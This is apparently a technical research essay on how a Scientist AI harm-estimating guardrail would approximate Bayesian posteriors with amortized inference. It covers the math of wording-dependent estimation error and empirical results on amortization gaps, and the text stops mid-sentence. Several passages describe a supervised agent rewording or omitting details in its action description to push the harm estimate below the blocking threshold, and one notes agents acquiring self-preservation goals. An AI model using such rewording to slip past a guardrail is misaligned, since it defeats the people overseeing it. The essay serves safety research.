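# Amortized inference error and wording-dependent harm estimates in Scientist AI

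## How a Scientist AI would estimate harm, and why it must approximate

A Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would learn to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Given a description of an action, it would return the probability that the action causes harm, and software around it would block the action if that probability were too high. Calculating the exact probability takes far too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The network's error can depend on the wording of the description, so one harmful action might get two different harm estimates when described in two ways.

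In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own. They worry that agents trained on human text or on rewards pick up goals that nobody specified, such as self-preservation. A system that only estimates probabilities could still help scientists, and it could also serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate reached a threshold.

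In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that would explain the data, and a neural network called the "inference machine" answers questions in light of those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research organisation LawZero and several partner institutions, recasts the design around a single trained function called the Predictor. The new design also requires training data that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". With such data, a question about harm is meant to be about whether the harm would happen, not what a person would write about it. The 2026 paper specifies requirements for such a system but does not report a trained one.

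### A weighted average over theories

A query is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the context or the proposed action and $y$ is the statement whose probability the user wants. The statement has to be true or false. The 2026 paper gives "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as an example that qualifies and "Hello!" as one that doesn't. For a guardrail, $y$ is a harm event $H$, which the designers choose and can write in ordinary language. For example, $H$ could be that the system has acted to make itself harder for people to inspect or shut down.

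A theory, written $\tau$, is one candidate account of how the world works, and it assigns its own probability to harm. Before any data come in, each theory has a prior weight. The 2025 proposal has this weight fall exponentially with the length of the theory, so that ten extra bits of description cost a factor of 1,024. The data then change the weights. Each theory's prior is multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to the records actually observed, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. With $D_n$ for a fixed dataset of $n$ records, the posterior weight of a theory and the resulting probability of harm are

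$$w_\tau = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D_n)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D_n)}, \qquad P_n(H \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} w_\tau\, P_\tau(H \mid x).$$

The quantity on the right is the posterior for the query. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) average over theories in this way in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assuming that $x$ carries no further information about which theory is true. If it did, the weights would also need to be updated on $x$.

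Two theories are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose one has weight 0.97 and gives harm a probability of 0.001, while the other has weight 0.03 and gives it 0.9. Then

$$P_n(H \mid x) = 0.97 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.9 = 0.00097 + 0.027 \approx 0.028.$$

The guardrail blocks the action because 0.028 exceeds the refusal threshold of 0.01. (This example leaves out a refinement in the 2026 rule, which compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.) Nearly all of the 0.028 comes from the theory that is probably false, so a system that kept only the most probable theory would report 0.001 and allow the action. Avoiding this failure is a large part of the case that Bengio and colleagues made for the Bayesian approach in 2025. They argued that when several explanations fit the data equally well, a network can satisfy ordinary training objectives by putting all its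 probability on one of them, which may be one that fails to predict the harm.

Averaging can understate the risk. If the second theory is true, the real risk is 0.9, about thirty times the average. The 2024 paper compares this to a committee whose members hold rival theories and may outvote the one who is right. It therefore also studies rules that take the highest harm probability given by any sufficiently plausible theory.

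To compare the rules, Bengio and colleagues ran a small simulation in which an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a set level counted as an explosion and ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes at each setting, the averaging guardrail had no explosions when its threshold was low and frequent ones when it was high. The worst-case rule rejected almost every action when many theories counted as plausible. So averaging can work, but only with a threshold lower than one might guess. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 successive actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each would end in an explosion about 93 per cent of the time. At 0.01 each, the same calculation gives about 22 per cent.

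### Why nobody can compute the sum

In that simulation, each theory was a string of ten binary digits, so there were 1,024 candidates. A computer can store a weight for each one and update all the weights after every observation.

The 2025 proposal sets no limit on the length of theories written in natural language or computer code, because a limit might exclude the truth. Even 300 bits, fewer than forty characters of plain text, allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ different strings, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are nonsense, and the prior gives long theories little weight, so a modest number of theories may well carry nearly all the weight, but they still have to be found. Bengio and colleagues liken the search to that of a visually impaired person with only an altimeter who wants to locate every mountain in the world. Reasoning by analogy with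 the mountains already visited helps, but without visiting every spot there is no guarantee that none is missing. In the two-theory example, missing the theory with less weight lowers the harm estimate from 0.028 to 0.001.

The other obstacle is that computing the answer is hard even under a single theory. A query almost never mentions everything that bears on the answer, so $P_\tau(H \mid x)$ is itself a sum over all the facts that the query leaves open. The 2025 proposal illustrates this with wet grass. Predicting wet grass from rain is easy, but inferring rain from wet grass means weighing snow, sleet and whether someone turned on the sprinklers, in every combination. Even a short theory can take far too much computation to use. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but nobody can compute perfect play from them.

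The difficulty of computing with a theory also affects the weight it receives. Weighing a theory requires the probability it gives to the data, and this too must be approximated when the theory is hard to compute with. According to the 2025 proposal, a poor approximation will tend to set that probability too low, which favors theories that are easier to compute with. The proposal treats this mostly as a benefit, since it explains why chemists do not start from the equations of quantum physics. It looks less benign for harm estimates, where a danger that shows up only after a long calculation could lose weight because the calculation is long.

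### Paying for each query, or paying once

There are two broad ways to approximate such a sum. The first is to do the calculation afresh for every query. If there are only a few theories, the program can enumerate them. If there are many, the standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the space of theories. At each step the program proposes a change to the current theory and accepts or rejects it using the ratio of the new theory's weight to the old one's. Because the rule uses only this ratio, the intractable total in the denominator cancels. In the long run the walk spends time at each theory in proportion to its posterior weight, so averaging the harm probabilities of the theories visited gives an estimate of $P_n(H \mid x)$.

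MCMC is guaranteed to sample theories in the right proportions only in the long run. High-weight theories can lie far apart with nothing plausible between them, and a walk that starts near one group may take impractically long to reach another. Bengio and colleagues cite this as the main reason that MCMC can be both slow and inaccurate. Even a perfect sampler can miss rare theories. In the two-theory example, a hundred independent draws miss the second theory about 5 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 0.001. A guardrail has to approve or block each action before the agent takes it, which leaves little time to get a better sample.

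The other way is amortized inference, which both versions of the Scientist AI adopt. Developers train one neural network on many queries to map a query directly to an approximate posterior. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, most of the computation happens once, during training, and serves all later queries, each of which takes only about as much computation as running the network. Besides being faster, the network may generalize to situations it never met in training, because it can learn regularities that carry over to them, whereas a separate MCMC run starts from nothing. Bengio and colleagues had already named amortized inference in 2024 as a plausible answer to the intractability problem, citing work on causal structures and language models as evidence that it is feasible. The later proposal is more cautious about scale, noting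 that such methods had so far handled only specialised theories with short descriptions.

The designers give up exactness on individual queries. The 2026 paper requires a training objective $J$ that is zero only when the Predictor's output $Q(y \mid x)$ equals $P_n(y \mid x)$ on every query in a fixed family, and positive otherwise. The target is therefore unique, and in principle more computing power brings the network closer to it. The 2025 proposal emphasizes this because the world model can generate synthetic training data, with computation as the only limit. But every actual training run ends with $J$ above zero. The remaining difference $Q(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)$ at a given query is the estimation error. Because the training loss aggregates over many queries, the error on a particular query can be large even when the loss is low. Bengio and colleagues accept that after finite training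 the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries, and they leave measuring this kind of uncertainty to future work.

If an MCMC estimate looks doubtful, the sampler can run longer. A network's answer to one query, by contrast, depends on what it learned from all the others, and part of its error, the amortization gap, arises only because all queries share one network. Running that network again on the same words gives the same answer, so both proposals allow for extra computation at run time. During this computation, a component, called the Explainer in the 2026 design, suggests intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate.

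### Two wordings, one threshold

The statements "The software update will leave the hospital without power" and "After the software update, the hospital will have no power" are true in the same circumstances, so they are equivalent queries. The exact sum gives them the same probability, but the network receives two different strings. Its outputs would agree if training had reduced the error to zero everywhere, but a finite training run doesn't guarantee this.

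Even a small disagreement could reverse the guardrail's decision. Suppose that under the first wording the network's output matches the correct weights, 0.97 and 0.03, and the estimate is 0.028. Under the second wording it behaves as if the dangerous theory had weight 0.01, two percentage points too low. The estimate becomes $0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.00999$, just under the threshold, and the guardrail allows the update. It is an open question for the whole proposal whether trained networks produce shifts like this between equivalent queries, and whether the shifts occur close enough to a threshold to matter.

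Wording-dependent error matters more if the agent under supervision writes the description of its own action, because the agent can search for a wording that lowers the harm estimate. An error common to all wordings is also a problem, but it doesn't give the agent this opportunity. The 2024 paper lists a version of this problem among its open problems, namely how to make sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

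The safety theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover adversarial queries or honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by limited computing power. It concerns dangerous Predictors, which Bengio and colleagues define as those whose deployment, guardrail included, raises the risk of $H$ beyond a set limit. They argue that training rarely produces one because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates. In one of their illustrations, harm occurs only if the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot wrongly passes 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They add that the theorem does not assume independence, and wording is a good reason to doubt that the errors are independent. If a certain phrasing lowers the harm estimate in one conversation, it will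 probably do so in others that use it, and the errors then occur together even though nothing in the Predictor aimed at harm.

The 2026 paper leaves empirical validation for later, so it does not measure how large the effect would be. It also gives no finished algorithm for turning raw text into training records. Evidence therefore has to come from the mathematics of approximation and from models built for other purposes. Ordinary language models are relevant to the plan because in 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing ones as short-term guardrails, until a full Scientist AI trained from scratch could replace them.

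## When two wordings should receive the same probability

The two sentences about the hospital should get the same number because a posterior attaches probability to events, and both sentences describe one event. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues express this with possible worlds. A world settles the truth of every statement in the system's language, and the posterior spreads a total probability of one over all the worlds. The probability of a statement is the share of that total held by the worlds in which it is true. Writing $[y]$ for the set of worlds where $y$ is true, and $[x]$ for the set where the context $x$ is true,

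$$P_n(y \mid x) = \frac{P_n([x] \cap [y])}{P_n([x])}.$$

The wording of $y$ affects this formula only by determining the set $[y]$. If $y'$ determines the same set, it has the same probability, and the same goes for two contexts that are true in the same worlds. This holds even if the posterior is poor. A poor prior might put the chance of a blackout at 0.4 when 0.01 would be sensible, but both wordings of the claim would still get 0.4.

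### Every sentence has its own variable

It is harder to say which sentences pick out the same worlds. Bengio and colleagues treat each statement as a string that names its own true-or-false variable. The two hospital sentences therefore name two different variables. Nothing in the formalism ties the two together, so it contains worlds in which one is true and the other false. (In formal logic the tie is automatic. The query language joins statements with symbols for "not" and "and", and $A \wedge B$ is true in exactly the same worlds as $B \wedge A$. But an English sentence that happens to contain the word "and" is still a single variable.)

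The two probabilities are therefore guaranteed to match only if the prior and the data leave no probability on worlds where one sentence is true and the other is false. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for causal models, which they represent as programs. Two programs can describe the same mechanism in different code, and the system has to learn that they are equivalent. Since each sentence has a separate variable, the system also has to learn which sentences are equivalent.

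They expect this to happen through what they call semantic anchoring. The Predictor would learn what a statement means from all the records that the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A theory in which one hospital sentence could be true and the other false would also have to explain why people use them interchangeably. That makes the theory longer, so it has less prior weight, and it fits the records no better.

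This seems plausible for ordinary phrases, but less so for a rare technical term or an abbreviation that one maintenance team invented last month, since the data may contain few other sentences to anchor it. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor should be uncertain or abstain where anchoring is weak. So even an exact posterior may give slightly different probabilities to two sentences that a competent reader would call synonymous.

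### Four causes of a difference

When two wordings get different estimates, there are four possible causes, and several can act together. Only estimation error is a fault of inference.

The wordings may differ in meaning. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, gives the example of "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?". Someone who knows the rules but has no board knows how to play but, in one sense, can't. The study suggests that even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may not be strictly equivalent. Differences this small can matter for harm. "The update will cut the hospital's mains supply" can be true even if backup generators keep the wards running, so it should have a higher probability than "The update will leave the hospital without power".

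Wording can also be evidence. The 2026 design stores most text as records that somebody wrote certain words, which it calls communication acts. "The contractor wrote A" and "The contractor wrote B" are different events even when A and B mean the same thing. Suppose that one contractor in a hundred intends sabotage, and that saboteurs use a particular euphemism in 60 per cent of their requests while honest contractors use it in 20 per cent. The probability of sabotage after the euphemism is then

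$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 0.029.$$

After plain wording, the same calculation gives about 0.005. The exact posterior thus differs nearly sixfold between two requests for the same action, and a system that ignored the difference would discard information. This cause of the difference disappears if the context states the action as a plain fact instead of reporting who described it and how, because the exact posterior then conditions on the action alone.

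A sentence may also be ambiguous. Take the proposed action "Take the ward offline". It probably means disconnecting the ward from the computer network, but it could mean cutting the ward's power. Suppose the posterior gives these readings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with a harm probability of 0.002 for disconnecting the network and 0.2 for cutting the power. The correct estimate for the ambiguous sentence is

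$$0.9 \times 0.002 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0218.$$

An unambiguous request to disconnect the network would get a harm probability of 0.002, and an unambiguous request to cut the power would get 0.2. Both estimates are correct, and so is the one for the ambiguous request.

Bengio and colleagues call their requirement for such cases semantic coverage. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading, except where the data deductively warrant excluding it. Any remaining ambiguity then shows up as uncertainty in the estimate. If a Predictor put all its weight on the network reading, it would report 0.002 for "Take the ward offline", and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action. With semantic coverage, the dangerous reading raises the estimate, so the guardrail is more likely to block the action. The requirement gives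 some protection against an agent that describes a dangerous action vaguely.

Semantic coverage is a weaker requirement than equal values for equivalent queries. The definition sets no numerical level at which excluding a reading counts as confident. Suppose the Predictor gives the power-cut reading a weight of 0.04 when the posterior gives it 0.1. It has hardly excluded that reading, but the estimate falls to $0.96 \times 0.002 + 0.04 \times 0.2 = 0.00992$, and the guardrail allows the action. Bengio and colleagues also assume semantic coverage without proving it. They cite the linguistic competence of existing language models and semantic anchoring in its support, but grant that competence alone does not guarantee that a factual statement has the intended meaning inside the system. They suggest checking the assumption with tests that include paraphrases and translations.

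The remaining cause is estimation error. The other three causes affect the exact posterior, so no amount of computation would or should remove them. The two estimates alone are not enough to determine which cause produced the gap between them. To prove that a gap includes estimation error, one needs a limit on how far apart the exact probabilities could be.

### How far two statements can differ

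For two statements in the same context, the limit follows from splitting each probability in two. The worlds in which $y$ is true are those where $y'$ is true as well and those where it isn't, so

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_n(y \wedge y' \mid x) + P_n(y \wedge \neg y' \mid x),$$

$$P_n(y' \mid x) = P_n(y \wedge y' \mid x) + P_n(\neg y \wedge y' \mid x).$$

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the shared term. The difference between two non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum, and here the sum is the probability that exactly one of the statements is true. Calling that probability $d$,

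$$\bigl|P_n(y \mid x) - P_n(y' \mid x)\bigr| \le P_n(\text{exactly one of } y, y' \mid x) = d.$$

For strictly equivalent statements, $d$ is zero, and any gap between the estimates is an error. For near-equivalents, $d$ is the largest gap that the difference in meaning can justify. If one statement implies the other, the implied statement must be at least as probable. A hospital without any power has lost its mains supply, so the probability of losing the mains can exceed the probability of losing all power by up to $d$, but it can't be lower.

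Suppose a Predictor gives 0.004 to one wording of a harm statement and 0.060 to another, and that the probability of one statement being true and the other false is at most 0.010. The estimates differ by 0.056, but the exact probabilities can differ by no more than 0.010. Errors in the two estimates must account for at least the remaining 0.046, so either the low estimate is at least 0.023 too low or the high estimate is at least 0.023 too high.

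With a refusal threshold of 0.01, it matters which estimate is wrong. If the low estimate is too low by at least 0.023, the correct value is at least 0.027 and the guardrail should have blocked the action. If the low estimate is exactly right, the high one is off by at least 0.046 and its correct value is at most 0.014. The inequality doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't detect an error that both wordings share, since two estimates of 0.004 satisfy it even when both should be 0.060.

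A person might judge the value of $d$ from the meanings of the sentences. The Predictor could also estimate it, because "exactly one of $y$ and $y'$ is true" is itself a statement that the query language can express. That estimate would have its own error. If the 0.010 in the example comes from the Predictor, its three answers are still incoherent, but the discrepancy of 0.046 may be split among three errors instead of two. The largest error must then be at least about 0.015, rather than at least 0.023.

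### Rewording the context

When an agent rewords the description of its action, the context changes from $x$ to $x'$ but the harm statement $H$ stays the same. This case needs a different limit because conditioning on an unlikely context magnifies small differences.

Conditioning on $x$ discards every world where $x$ is false and divides the probability of each remaining world by $P_n(x)$. Conditioning on $x'$ does the same with $P_n(x')$. A world in the overlap, where both contexts are true, survives both operations. In each case it ends up with at least its original probability divided by the larger of the two context probabilities. The two conditional distributions therefore have in common a total of at least

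$$s = \frac{P_n(x \wedge x')}{\max\{P_n(x),\, P_n(x')\}}.$$

This common part contributes equally to both harm probabilities. They can differ only through what is left, which is $1 - s$ of each distribution. In the most extreme case, all of the leftover part leads to harm under one context and none of it under the other, so

$$\bigl|P_n(H \mid x) - P_n(H \mid x')\bigr| \le 1 - \frac{P_n(x \wedge x')}{\max\{P_n(x),\, P_n(x')\}}.$$

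Suppose the contexts $x$ and $x'$ each have probability 0.001, and both are true with probability 0.0009. Then $s$ is 0.9, and the exact harm probabilities can differ by up to 0.1. They differ by the full 0.1 if harm is certain in the worlds where only $x$ is true and impossible everywhere else, because the harm probability is then 0.1 given $x$ and zero given $x'$. With a threshold of 0.01, an exact posterior would block the description $x$ and allow $x'$.

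These contexts look almost identical under the rule for statements, because the probability that exactly one of them is true is only 0.0002. But each context is so unlikely that the mismatch makes up a tenth of its probability. Detailed descriptions of particular actions nearly always have very low probabilities, so they should be compared by how often one holds when the other does. To bring the limit down to 0.001, two equally probable descriptions must both hold in 99.9 per cent of the worlds where either holds.

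<br>

Leaving out a detail loosens the limit much further. "Install the update" covers every case of "Install the update without testing it" and many others. If the shorter description is twice as probable as the longer one, $s$ is 0.5, and the harm probabilities can differ by as much as 0.5 without any estimation error. An agent that drops the words "without testing it" exploits a real difference in meaning, and it could do the same with a perfect Predictor. The estimates of 0.004 and 0.060 that proved an error between two statements would not prove one here, or in the earlier case where the limit was 0.1.

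If both the context and the harm statement change, the limits add, because one can compare $(x, y)$ with $(x, y')$ using the rule for statements, and then $(x, y')$ with $(x', y')$ using the rule for contexts.

### Truth probability and string probability

Everything so far concerns the probability that a sentence is true. A language model's basic output is the probability of a string of words. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string. Researchers usually report the negative logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum:

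$$-\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}).$$

*Apples to Apples?* calls this the sentence-level negative log-likelihood. A lower value means a more probable string, but the value doesn't measure truth. A false but popular saying can be a much more probable string than a long, accurate description of a circuit board.

String probabilities change with wording even when the meaning stays much the same. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions written by people: two independent translations and a heavily reworded version of each. Using small models trained on European Parliament text, they compared the negative log-likelihood per token of each English sentence with those of its German versions. For 47 per cent of the sentences, the English value fell between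 the German values, so the choice of German wording decided which language looked easier to predict. With a single model trained on many languages, the figure was 51 per cent. The average negative log-likelihood per token for German was 5.89 using the easiest version of every sentence and 7.23 using the hardest, compared with 6.91 for English.

Poelman and de Lhoneux conclude that such scores measure information content (how predictable a text is), not meaning. *Apples to Apples?* disputes part of their method, arguing that paraphrases often carry different information, so nobody should expect them to have equal string probabilities. When its experiment used only the two independent translations, the sentence-level scores ranked English and German consistently, although the ranking stabilized only with samples of around 500 sentences.

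The disagreement matters for ranking languages, but string probabilities would differ even between perfect synonyms. Suppose writers have ten interchangeable ways to report a blackout and use each equally often. Each string then gets a tenth of the probability that they report it at all, because each report uses only one wording. But all ten statements can be true at once, so if the chance of a blackout is 0.03, each is true with probability 0.03. A wording effect in string probabilities is therefore not evidence of error in harm estimates. That evidence has to come from experiments in which researchers ask models whether something is true or how likely it is.

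String probabilities and truth probabilities are still related. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI could in principle recover a language model's next-token probabilities from its own truth probabilities. For a given opening of a text, one introduces a statement that is true if the text continues with a particular token. The probability that this statement is true is the probability of that token. A string probability is therefore the truth probability of a claim about what somebody writes. "Someone writes these words" and "someone writes those words" are different events, as they were for the contractor's two requests.

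Turning a language model into a guardrail requires care for the same reason. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) separates three things a model's output probabilities might represent: how a text continues, which answer the model should give, and how likely an event is in the world. A model trained to give the best answer should put most of its probability on its best guess, even when that guess is far from certain. Suppose a guardrail's harm estimate is the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether an action will cause harm. If the real probability of harm is 0.028, the best one-word answer is "no". The model could then give "yes" a probability far below 0.01, and the guardrail would allow an action it should have blocked.

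## How a shared network leaves a different error at each query

Estimation error in an amortized system has two main sources. The network can output only certain kinds of distribution, and the same network has to answer every query. Researchers have measured both in systems that model images, curves and tables of data, where a slower method can give a nearly exact answer for comparison.

### Splitting the gap in two

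The usual measure of how far an approximate distribution $q$ lies from the exact distribution $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions over theories it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\ln\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}.$$

The logarithm is positive for a theory to which $q$ gives too much weight and negative for one to which it gives too little. The factor $q(\tau)$ makes each theory count in proportion to its weight in the approximation rather than its correct weight. The total is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

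In the hospital example, the second wording shifted the weights from 0.97 and 0.03 to 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.97} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.03} \approx 0.020 - 0.011 = 0.009 \text{ nats}.$$

So an error of 0.009 nats was enough to get the update past the guardrail.

This sum requires the exact distribution, which in realistic cases nobody can compute. Variational inference, the method from which the standard definitions come, works around this. Let $x$ be the observed input and $z$ whatever is hidden, such as the true theory. The joint probability $p(x, z)$ is usually easy to compute even when $p(z \mid x)$ is not. A computer can therefore estimate a quantity known as the evidence lower bound:

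$$\mathcal{L}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(x, z) - \ln q(z \mid x)\bigr].$$

Since $p(x,z) = p(x)\,p(z \mid x)$, rearranging gives

$$\ln p(x) = \mathcal{L}[q] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z \mid x)\bigr).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the bound by one nat lowers the divergence by one nat. An optimizer can therefore reduce the divergence without computing it.

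Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call this divergence the inference gap and split it in two. Let $q^*$ be the best distribution for this particular $x$ within the family that the system can express, and let $q$ be the one that the shared network outputs. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\Vert\, p)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\Vert\, p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

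The approximation gap is the divergence that remains no matter how long an optimizer runs on this one input. For example, a family that can only put all its weight on a single theory can't represent weights of 0.97 and 0.03 on two theories. The amortization gap is the extra divergence from using the shared network's output instead of $q^*$. It can't be negative, because the network's output belongs to the same family and $q^*$ is the best member. Both gaps are defined separately for each $x$, so a system has as many amortization gaps as it has possible inputs.

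A network can miss $q^*$ because no setting of its parameters gives the right output for every input, or because training stopped before finding the best setting. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) attributes only the first kind of error to amortization and calls the second the optimization gap. Longer training can reduce the optimization gap, but reducing the first kind of error requires a different network.

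### How large the two parts were

Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps in variational autoencoders, which consist of two networks. The decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image. The encoder performs the amortized inference by taking an image and outputting a distribution over the hidden numbers that might have produced it. They trained the autoencoders on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs, simplified so that each colour channel of a pixel was on or off (3-bit CIFAR).

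To find $q^*$ for an image, they started from the prior distribution, without using the encoder, and adjusted the parameters for that image alone. They stopped when the average bound over 100 steps had failed to improve ten times in a row. This was slow, so they did it for only 1,000 images from each of the first two datasets and 100 of the photographs. They estimated $\ln p(x)$ with two compute-intensive sampling methods and took the higher value. In a check on simulated data, the sampling estimate was accurate to within about 0.1 nats for the first two datasets and 1 nat for the photographs.

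They did all this for two families of distributions. The simple family gives each hidden number its own bell curve, independent of the others. The flexible family passes such curves through further learned transformations, which can bend them into more complicated shapes. The average gaps on training images, in nats, were:

| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
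| MNIST | simple | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | simple | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | simple | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The amortization gap grew with the difficulty of the images. On the photographs, it made up 72 per cent of the inference gap with the simple family and 96 per cent with the flexible one. These values don't translate into errors in a harm probability, because each model had 50 hidden numbers and the divergence accumulates over all of them. But they suggest that on hard inputs, sharing one network can add more to the inference gap than the limits of the family do.

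When Cremer and colleagues enlarged the encoder from 200 to 500 units per layer, the amortization gap with the simple family fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on the digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on the clothing. On held-out images, however, a larger encoder did noticeably worse than a smaller one with a flexible family, because it had overfitted the training images. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets of images, so the weakness was in the shared network, and it appeared even on images of the same kind as those in training.

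These experiments may make amortized inference look more accurate than it is, because the decoder trains alongside the encoder. The exact posterior therefore changes during training, and Cremer and colleagues found that it shifts towards shapes that the permitted family can fit. With the simple family on MNIST, the approximation gap was 3.90 nats for a decoder without hidden layers and 1.63 nats for one with four, which had more freedom to adapt. The posterior of a Scientist AI follows from a fixed prior and fixed records, so it can't become easier to approximate in this way.

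### When one network can match separate optimization

A network always gives the same output for the same input, so if two cases have the same input but different best answers, training cannot make the network right on both. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, express this limit as a condition on the statistical model.

Margossian and Blei study models in which each observation $x_n$ has its own hidden variable $z_n$, and a global parameter $\theta$ may affect all of them. Separate optimization fits one distribution per hidden variable, while amortization learns a function that takes $x_n$ and returns the distribution for $z_n$. The amortization gap can close only if some function returns the separately optimized distribution for every $n$. Margossian and Blei prove that such a function exists, in general, exactly when the model is a simple hierarchical one,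 meaning that once $\theta$ is known, each hidden variable is directly connected only to its own observation.

Their simplest example shows why this works. Suppose that $x_n$ equals $\theta + a z_n$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, where $a$ is a known constant. The separately optimized distribution for $z_n$ then has mean

$$\frac{a}{\sigma^2 + a^2}\,(x_n - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the observations. The answer for $z_n$ thus depends on the whole dataset, but only through $\bar{x}$, which is the same for every $n$. A shared function can absorb it as a constant. It needs a slope, an intercept and one variance, so three learned numbers close the gap for 10,000 observations as well as for ten.

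The condition fails when observations influence one another's hidden variables unequally. In a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences, each hidden state depends on the one before it. An observation therefore provides a lot of information about nearby states and little about distant ones, so no single constant can summarize its influence. Margossian and Blei show that for some of these models, no function can close the gap unless it takes the entire dataset as input, however large the network is. Gaussian processes, which model smooth curves, have the same problem.

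Sometimes the network is large enough but lacks a necessary input. In one of the time series, the hidden variable depends on both the previous and current observations. A small network with four units per layer matched separate optimization when it received both observations, but a network with twenty units that received only the current one did not.

A Scientist AI seems to be one of the cases where zero error is possible. The records $D_n$ are the same for all queries, as $\bar{x}$ is for all observations, and the Predictor receives the full text of $x$ and $y$. A function with zero error therefore exists, namely the posterior itself. But the posterior may take far too much computation, and training may fail to find an adequate function even when one is feasible to compute. In one of Margossian and Blei's examples, a network with four units per layer was large enough to close the gap, yet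 from some random starting points training had not converged after 20,000 steps. The condition also ensures only that identical inputs produce identical outputs, so two inputs with the same meaning but different wording may still produce different ones.

### Information lost inside the network

A network can receive the full input and still discard part of it before computing the answer. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyzes the resulting error in a case where the exact answer has a formula. A Gaussian process takes measurements of an unknown curve at a few points and returns a distribution over its value anywhere else. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements $n$. A neural process replaces it with a network that encodes each measurement separately, averages the codes, and computes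 a prediction from the average.

Young defines the amortization gap as Cremer and colleagues do, but separately for each context (set of measurements). In the simplified neural process that Young analyses, the family of distributions the network can output includes the exact posterior. The approximation gap is zero, so any divergence from the exact posterior is due to amortization.

Averaging causes such a divergence even with two measurements. In Young's example, the codes for measurements at positions 0.10 and 0.90 on a line from 0 to 1 average to zero, as do the codes for measurements at 0.45 and 0.55. The first pair should reduce the posterior variance to 0.30, while the second is much less informative and should leave it at 0.94. A network that receives only the average must give both pairs the same variance. A compromise value produces a divergence of 0.17 nats for the first pair and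 0.04 for the second.

The expected gap shrinks as the number of measurements $n$ grows, at a rate that depends on how the network combines the codes. The exact variance depends on products of the codes' components, which can't be recovered from the plain average. Young shows that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with plain averaging. If the network averages the products instead, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. In a numerical test with three-component codes, going from 50 to 500 measurements reduced the gap from 0.0082 to 0.0014 nats with plain averaging, and from 0.0016 to 0.000028 nats with products. The fitted rates were $n^{-0.81}$ and $n^{-1.75}$, a little slower than predicted. The test used idealized codes and a linear estimate of the variance, not a trained network.

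Young did train a network to test a different error, which resembles a wording effect because a detail that should make no difference changes the answer. In a Gaussian process with a known prior, the exact variance depends on where the measurements are but not on the values measured. Young's network, a neural process, mixes positions and values in its codes, so the values can affect its variance estimate. Young kept the positions fixed, redrew the values many times, and recorded how much the estimate moved. The part of this spread due to measurement noise fell from 0.015 with 5 measurements to 0.0008 with 1,000, but the part due to the shape of the curve stayed at about 0.21 throughout.

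### What a low average loss permits

Suppose that unusual wordings make up 1 per cent of the training weight, that the Predictor's root-mean-square error on them is 0.1, and that it makes no error on the rest. The mean squared error is

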